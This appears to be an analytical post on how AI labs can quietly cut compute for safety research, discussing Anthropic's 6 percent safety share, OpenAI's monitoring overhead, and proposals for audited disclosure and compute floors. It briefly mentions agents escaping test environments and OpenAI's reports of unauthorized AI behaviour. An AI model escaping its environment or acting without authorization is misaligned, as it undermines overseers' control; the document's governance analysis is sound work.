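1. A lab can take compute from a team in small amounts while everyone on the team keeps their job.
2. Only the company's internal records show that it has done so.
3. If the agenda is compute-bound, losing the compute is enough to stop the work.
4. Therefore compute-bound agendas are the easiest to starve quietly.

### Cutting compute a little at a time

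The quarterly reviews at OpenAI and the daily meetings at Anthropic give executives many chances to cut compute in small steps. Suppose a lab took 5 percent of team A's remaining GPUs each month. After a year the team would have 54 of its original 100, and it would finish about one project every two months instead of one a month. No single cut would give anyone much reason to resign. A lab can even reduce a team's research without taking any GPUs away, because the same number of GPUs supports fewer experiments as models grow.

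However, labs can also reduce staff gradually by not replacing people who leave. A company-wide hiring freeze also looks even-handed, but it harms team B, which has spare GPUs, far more than team A, which has spare researchers.

The main difference between cutting compute and relying on attrition is how much control managers have. They decide how fast a team's compute falls and can aim the cut at one project. Attrition depends on who happens to leave, and it may take a year to set a project back as much as one compute review can in an afternoon.

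### Who can read the records

Outsiders can't currently see compute cuts because labs don't publish their allocations. Inside a lab, though, compute use is better recorded than other inputs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every AI company keep a database of all its computing work, with an entry for each research job listing its GPU-hours, owner, chip type, time, code and data. Labs probably log much of this already, since they have to schedule jobs and pay for chips. An auditor could use such a database to work out how much compute an agenda received in any month, even years later.

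Some financial data also shows compute spending more clearly than staff spending. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but can't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. None of these categories shows how much was spent on safety.

At OpenAI, the two kinds of loss stayed hidden for similar lengths of time. The total number of AGI safety staff lost in 2024 took up to eight months to become public. Superalignment's compute shortage took six to ten months, depending on whether it began after the board crisis or when the team was formed. Only the size of the shortage stayed hidden for much longer. In both cases the public found out because people left OpenAI and talked.

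These cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude any agenda that a lab starved without anyone noticing. The cases therefore can't show how often labs starve agendas or which input labs usually cut.

### What a cut does to the research

Losing compute rarely stops a compute-bound agenda completely. Even after a large cut, researchers can run smaller experiments and produce something.

This makes the loss harder to notice. An interpretability team that no longer had the compute to train sparse autoencoders on its company's largest model could still train them on small public models and publish papers with familiar titles. An outsider would have to notice that the team had stopped working on the newest models, then guess whether it lacked compute or had lost interest. Google DeepMind's team did lose interest in sparse autoencoders, and outsiders know this only because it published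 its reasons.

But a compute-limited team knows it is short of compute, so its members have a specific complaint to take to executives or reporters. Superalignment's researchers complained for months before they left. Compute cuts are therefore hidden mainly from outsiders, and only while the people who know about them have reasons not to speak.

### Work that products need

Some safety work uses a lot of compute and still gets more of it. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. It introduced the system after the July attack on Hugging Face and internal tests on 7 August, which left the company unable to rule out that Astra had reached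 the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Executives thus slowed the company's main business and gave compute to safety, which they had seldom done for Superalignment.

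The difference is that OpenAI needed the monitoring to resume training and release Astra. Managers who judge projects by return on investment, as Krishna Rao said Anthropic does, will find compute for this kind of work. They have less reason to find it for a team that trains deceptive models to study them, or one that tries to interpret the whole of a model already on sale. To be exposed to cuts, an agenda must therefore be both compute-bound and far from anything the company needs for its next release.

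How well a product connection protects research from cuts can change quickly. Research on how agents escape from test environments might have looked remote before July 2026, but the company needed it after the attack.

### Attention leaves even fewer traces

The strongest challenge to the argument is that a team can lose leadership's attention while keeping its budget and staff. When executives stop reading a team's reports, no log records it, and even the team may not know. A manager can still truthfully tell the board that the team has the same GPUs and people as last year.

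A team that loses decision-makers' attention isn't starved if it still produces published methods that outsiders can use. But a judgement that a model is unsafe to release is useful only if the people who set the release date act on it. For evaluations and safety cases, losing those people's attention can make all the other inputs worthless without changing the number of reports.

When a research agenda loses a lab's attention, some evidence eventually appears, since the lab may release a model despite a warning or a researcher may resign and explain why. But unless someone publishes the warning, outsiders can't tell a release made despite one from a release that had none.

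| Input cut | Speed of a cut | Reversibility | Traces left | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Hours or days for a refused request, up to a quarter for a budget | High, though the team can't recover the time it lost | Job logs, budgets, refused requests | The team at once; outsiders after a leak or a disclosure |
| Staff, by transfer or closure | Days to weeks | Moderate while the people are still at the company | Organization charts, memos, new job titles | All employees; the press usually within weeks |
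| Staff, by not replacing leavers | Months to years | Low, because a successor takes months to find and train | Vacancies, shorter author lists | The team gradually; outsiders when someone counts |
| Leadership attention | Immediate | High in principle, but past decisions stand | Almost none, apart from unanswered reports | Sometimes nobody, including the team |

Of the inputs a lab budgets, compute can be cut most quietly. Executive attention can be withdrawn even more quietly, so compute-limited agendas are the easiest to starve unnoticed only if we exclude agendas that depend on executives. Unlike attention, compute can be measured, and a company can publish its chip-hours, which matters for remedies.

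### What Anthropic's 6 percent shows

Anthropic published such a count on 17 September 2026, estimating that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how much of the company's AI research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

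News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, published by Reuters, reports it as safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI, and Business Today reads it the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), published five weeks later, instead describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, reports that safety monitoring took 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research being done". That range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares, so three of the four accounts favor the Reuters version. All four agree on the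 6 percent.

If Reuters is right, agents do a disproportionate share of Anthropic's safety research. Suppose AI-run research used a quarter of all research compute. Safety's 12 percent share of that quarter would be 3 percent of all research compute, or half of all safety compute. Much of Anthropic's safety work would then depend on agents that a single allocation decision could take away.

The 6 percent applies only to research compute, which was at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If the July share was typical, safety research took about 4 percent of the whole bill, or around $2 million a day. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a little over an hour of that safety spending would pay for all the chip time used for Gemma Scope.

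### What a single share hides

Even if a lab regularly published an accurate share, readers would learn little about any one agenda. Anthropic spent nearly $1 billion a month on research compute in the first half of the year. At that rate, a share that rounds to 6 percent could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5 percent, a range of about $10 million a month. A lab could cancel a hundred projects the size of Gemma Scope every month without changing the published number.

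A lab could also move compute from one safety team to another. If interpretability lost half its chips and evaluations gained the same number, total safety compute would not change. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's preference for testing current models over more theoretical work would encourage this kind of move.

Anthropic's figure also covers a single week, which the company chose. Large training experiments come in bursts, so safety's share could be much higher in a week with one big run than in the week after. One week can't show the downward trend that would reveal starvation. If the company repeats the measurement regularly, as it says it will, a fall from 6 percent to 3 would be hard to miss and would give reporters something definite to ask about.

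Business Today reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. A lab could dissolve its whole conceptual team and barely change the share of its compute that goes to safety.

### What other labs publish

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published such a share. OpenAI has not given a current figure, even when five senators asked for one in 2024. The day before Anthropic published its measurements, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its AI systems and disclosed six cases, according to Soni. Those reports may be useful to evaluators, but they don't show how much OpenAI spends looking for such behavior. Google DeepMind has published the size of individual projects, such as Gemma Scope 2, but no total.

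Anthropic wants other labs to publish comparable measurements, though it concedes that no standard method exists, so a lab that reported 12 percent might be doing less safety research than one that reported 6 percent.

### What should count as safety compute

OpenAI's monitoring system shows why the definition matters. The 20 percent overhead applies to the work that the system covers. If that work makes up a fraction c of the company's compute before monitoring, then monitoring's share of the new total is

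share = 0.2c / (1 + 0.2c)

| Work covered by monitoring (c) | Monitoring's share of total compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

OpenAI hasn't said what fraction its monitoring covers. If it covered a quarter, monitoring alone would take more of the company's compute than the roughly 4 percent that Anthropic seems to use for all its safety research. If it covered everything, monitoring would take close to the fifth of OpenAI's computing resources that Altman said in 2024 the company would give to safety efforts, even if researchers received no additional GPUs.

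Monitoring is valuable, and a lab can fairly count the compute it uses as safety compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, points out that some safety methods, such as better monitoring, need a lot of compute when a model runs. (The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI.) But monitoring compute rises and falls with the amount of work it covers, so a lab that doubled its riskiest training runs would also double its monitoring and appear more committed to safety.

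Adding safety research and monitoring together can also hide a cut to research. Suppose a lab spends 6 units out of 100 on safety research, then introduces monitoring that takes 5 units, 2 of them from the safety research budget. Its combined safety share rises from 6 to 9 percent, while its spending on research into long-term problems falls by a third.

Dean and Larsen avoid this by counting safeguard classifiers, the programs that check for misuse by customers, separately. In their invented example, a company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, 2 percent on customer use that later feeds into training, 4 percent on safeguard classifiers, 64 percent on capabilities research and 4 percent on other research, and leaves 7 percent idle. The 4 percent for other research is about 6 percent of all research compute, close to Anthropic's figure.

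Labs also need a rule for counting mixed work, because research that makes a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability, and therefore calls its figures conservative. Dean and Larsen go further and count any compute that improves capabilities as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. Suppose 4 of 100 units of research compute go to pure safety work, 4 to work that is mainly about safety but helps capabilities a little, and 6 to work that serves both equally. The safety share is 4 percent under Dean and Larsen's rule, presumably 8 percent under Anthropic's, and 14 percent if all the mixed work counts as safety.

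A strict counting rule helps detect quiet starvation, because the work it still counts has the least commercial protection. But Dean and Larsen designed their rule to check whether companies have slowed down AI development, and their "non-capabilities" category could include research that has little to do with alignment. A lab wanting to show its commitment to alignment would need at least three separate figures: one for protecting the systems it already runs, one for testing the next release, and one for studying problems that current models may not yet have. The third figure is the most worth publishing on its own, because executives can cut that work without delaying a product.

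### From a number to an audited account

Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their allocation about every two weeks, explain their method, and estimate the error. A third-party auditor would check it. They want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving as soon as possible to one with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

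They argue that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check whether capabilities research has fallen from two thirds of a company's compute to a fifth, as in their example of a slowdown. It would be a poor check on safety research that takes 4 percent of the total. If the error means 6 percentage points of all compute, it is larger than safety research's entire share.

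Their most useful idea for detecting starvation is for each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. An agenda that uses 1 percent of this compute would have about a 26 percent chance of appearing in any one report. If it kept its compute for six months, it would have about a 2 percent chance of missing all 13 reports. If an interpretability agenda appeared regularly and then vanished for half a year, that would therefore be strong evidence that its compute had fallen. The company would have to explain the change, as Google DeepMind's team did voluntarily.

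A team working on the definition of control would almost never appear in the sample, whether it was thriving or had disbanded, because the chance of selection depends on compute.

Embedded auditors could learn more than readers of a published table. Anthropic says it will place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, with access to its processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and that they will monitor measurements such as the compute share. They could also notice that a team has had unfilled posts for months, or that nobody answered its last report. Whether they may publish what they notice will depend on their agreements with the company.

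### Proposals for a guaranteed share

Some people want to require labs to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. AI Futures Project responded with proposals that the government could apply within the United States first. One would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum was inspired by a suggestion from Evan Hubinger, whose experiments on hidden goals need repeated training runs.

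The group suggests piloting a minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent instead of beginning at 25. The pilot would start around 5 percent, where little would be lost if a company spent all of it on capabilities. Anthropic may already be near that level, at about 4 percent of its total bill, so the initial minimum would hardly change how much it spends. A 25 percent minimum would require about six times as much safety compute as Anthropic seems to use now.

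The proposal's most distinctive feature is how it would stop companies from relabeling ordinary research as safety work. AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell the two apart, because companies know much more about their research than regulators do and most research mixes both. So the proposal would have companies publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety compute, with limited exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A company that did capabilities research on that compute would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve further redactions in individual cases, and companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

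Publishing the code and results of every safety project at a lab would reveal more about allocation than any stated percentage could. Outsiders could see which agendas were running large experiments and which had stopped. Publication would also have made it easier to check the Superalignment promise, which had no schedule, unit or auditor.

But a company that has to publish its safety experiments may refuse to use its newest model or production code in them, which makes the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. AI Futures Project therefore recommends adjusting the rules during a trial before raising the minimum compute for safety. Under its alternative, the research could stay private, and third-party auditors would check that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the company gained in capabilities. The minimum would depend on those gains.

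If the diminishing returns assumed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* held at low shares, raising safety's share of compute from 4 to 25 percent would only about double the knowledge gained from safety research. This is an average, and individual agendas would respond very differently.

A legal minimum also looks unlikely in the United States for now. Ghaffary reported in September that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. A company could still adopt a minimum voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2023, but its executives could ignore it unless it came with an audit.

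### What a compute floor does for each team

The effect of a minimum share, or floor, depends on what limits a team. If a floor raised every safety team's compute sixfold and the lab hired nobody, compute-limited teams would gain more than staff-limited ones.

| Team | Projects per month now | With six times the GPUs | Limit after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, retraining models | 1 | 2 | Staff |
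| Team B, without agents | 2 | 2 | Staff |
| Team B, with agents | 3.3 | 8 | Staff |
| Conceptual team with no GPUs | No change | No change | Staff or attention |

Team A benefits most clearly. Its 600 GPUs could support 6 projects a month, but its 8 researchers can finish only 2, so two thirds of the chips would sit idle unless the lab hired 16 more people or the team ran larger experiments. Larger experiments may be worthwhile, since some problems appear only in the most capable models. The floor would also prevent slow monthly cuts that could otherwise shrink the team without anyone outside noticing, provided the lab didn't move the compute to another safety team.

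A floor can indirectly help a headcount-bound team such as Team B. Without agents, Team B already has more chips than it needs, so extra ones add nothing. With agents, it can turn the same chips into labor, and its output more than doubles before the human part of the work becomes the limit. A floor will therefore protect more kinds of research as agents improve, provided each team keeps people who can choose problems and judge results.

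Conceptual researchers gain nothing directly from a compute target. They may lose if a lab fills its vacancies with engineers who can run large jobs and treats meeting the target as proof that it has done enough. A lab could meet a 25 percent requirement with a few engineers running enormous experiments while its threat modeling and safety cases went unstaffed, because the requirement wouldn't stop executives from cutting anything other than compute.

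Outside nonprofits would face the same limits. A company that donated compute to METR would help it run longer tests but would do nothing about its shortage of skilled staff.

Staff and attention would need separate guarantees. For staff, a lab could publish how many researchers work on each agenda and commit to filling vacancies within a set time. The published numbers would reveal attrition much sooner than a former employee's count would, but a manager could still give the researchers other work without changing their titles.

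Attention is harder to guarantee, but another proposal from AI Futures Project comes close. The government would set a maximum level of risk, and independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate whether each company stayed below it. A company could lower its estimated risk by, for example, giving a named person responsibility for responding to evidence that a model is misaligned and the authority to withdraw it from use. Executives would then have a reason to read what evaluators write, because they could lose permission to continue if they ignored it.

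AI Futures Project concedes that companies would press the assessors to rate their systems as safe, and that this approach may not give companies enough reason to do long-run alignment research. The assessors would judge risk over a specific future period, so a study of how to control systems that don't exist yet might not lower a company's estimated risk for years. Researchers on such questions would still need an executive willing to support them without being required to.
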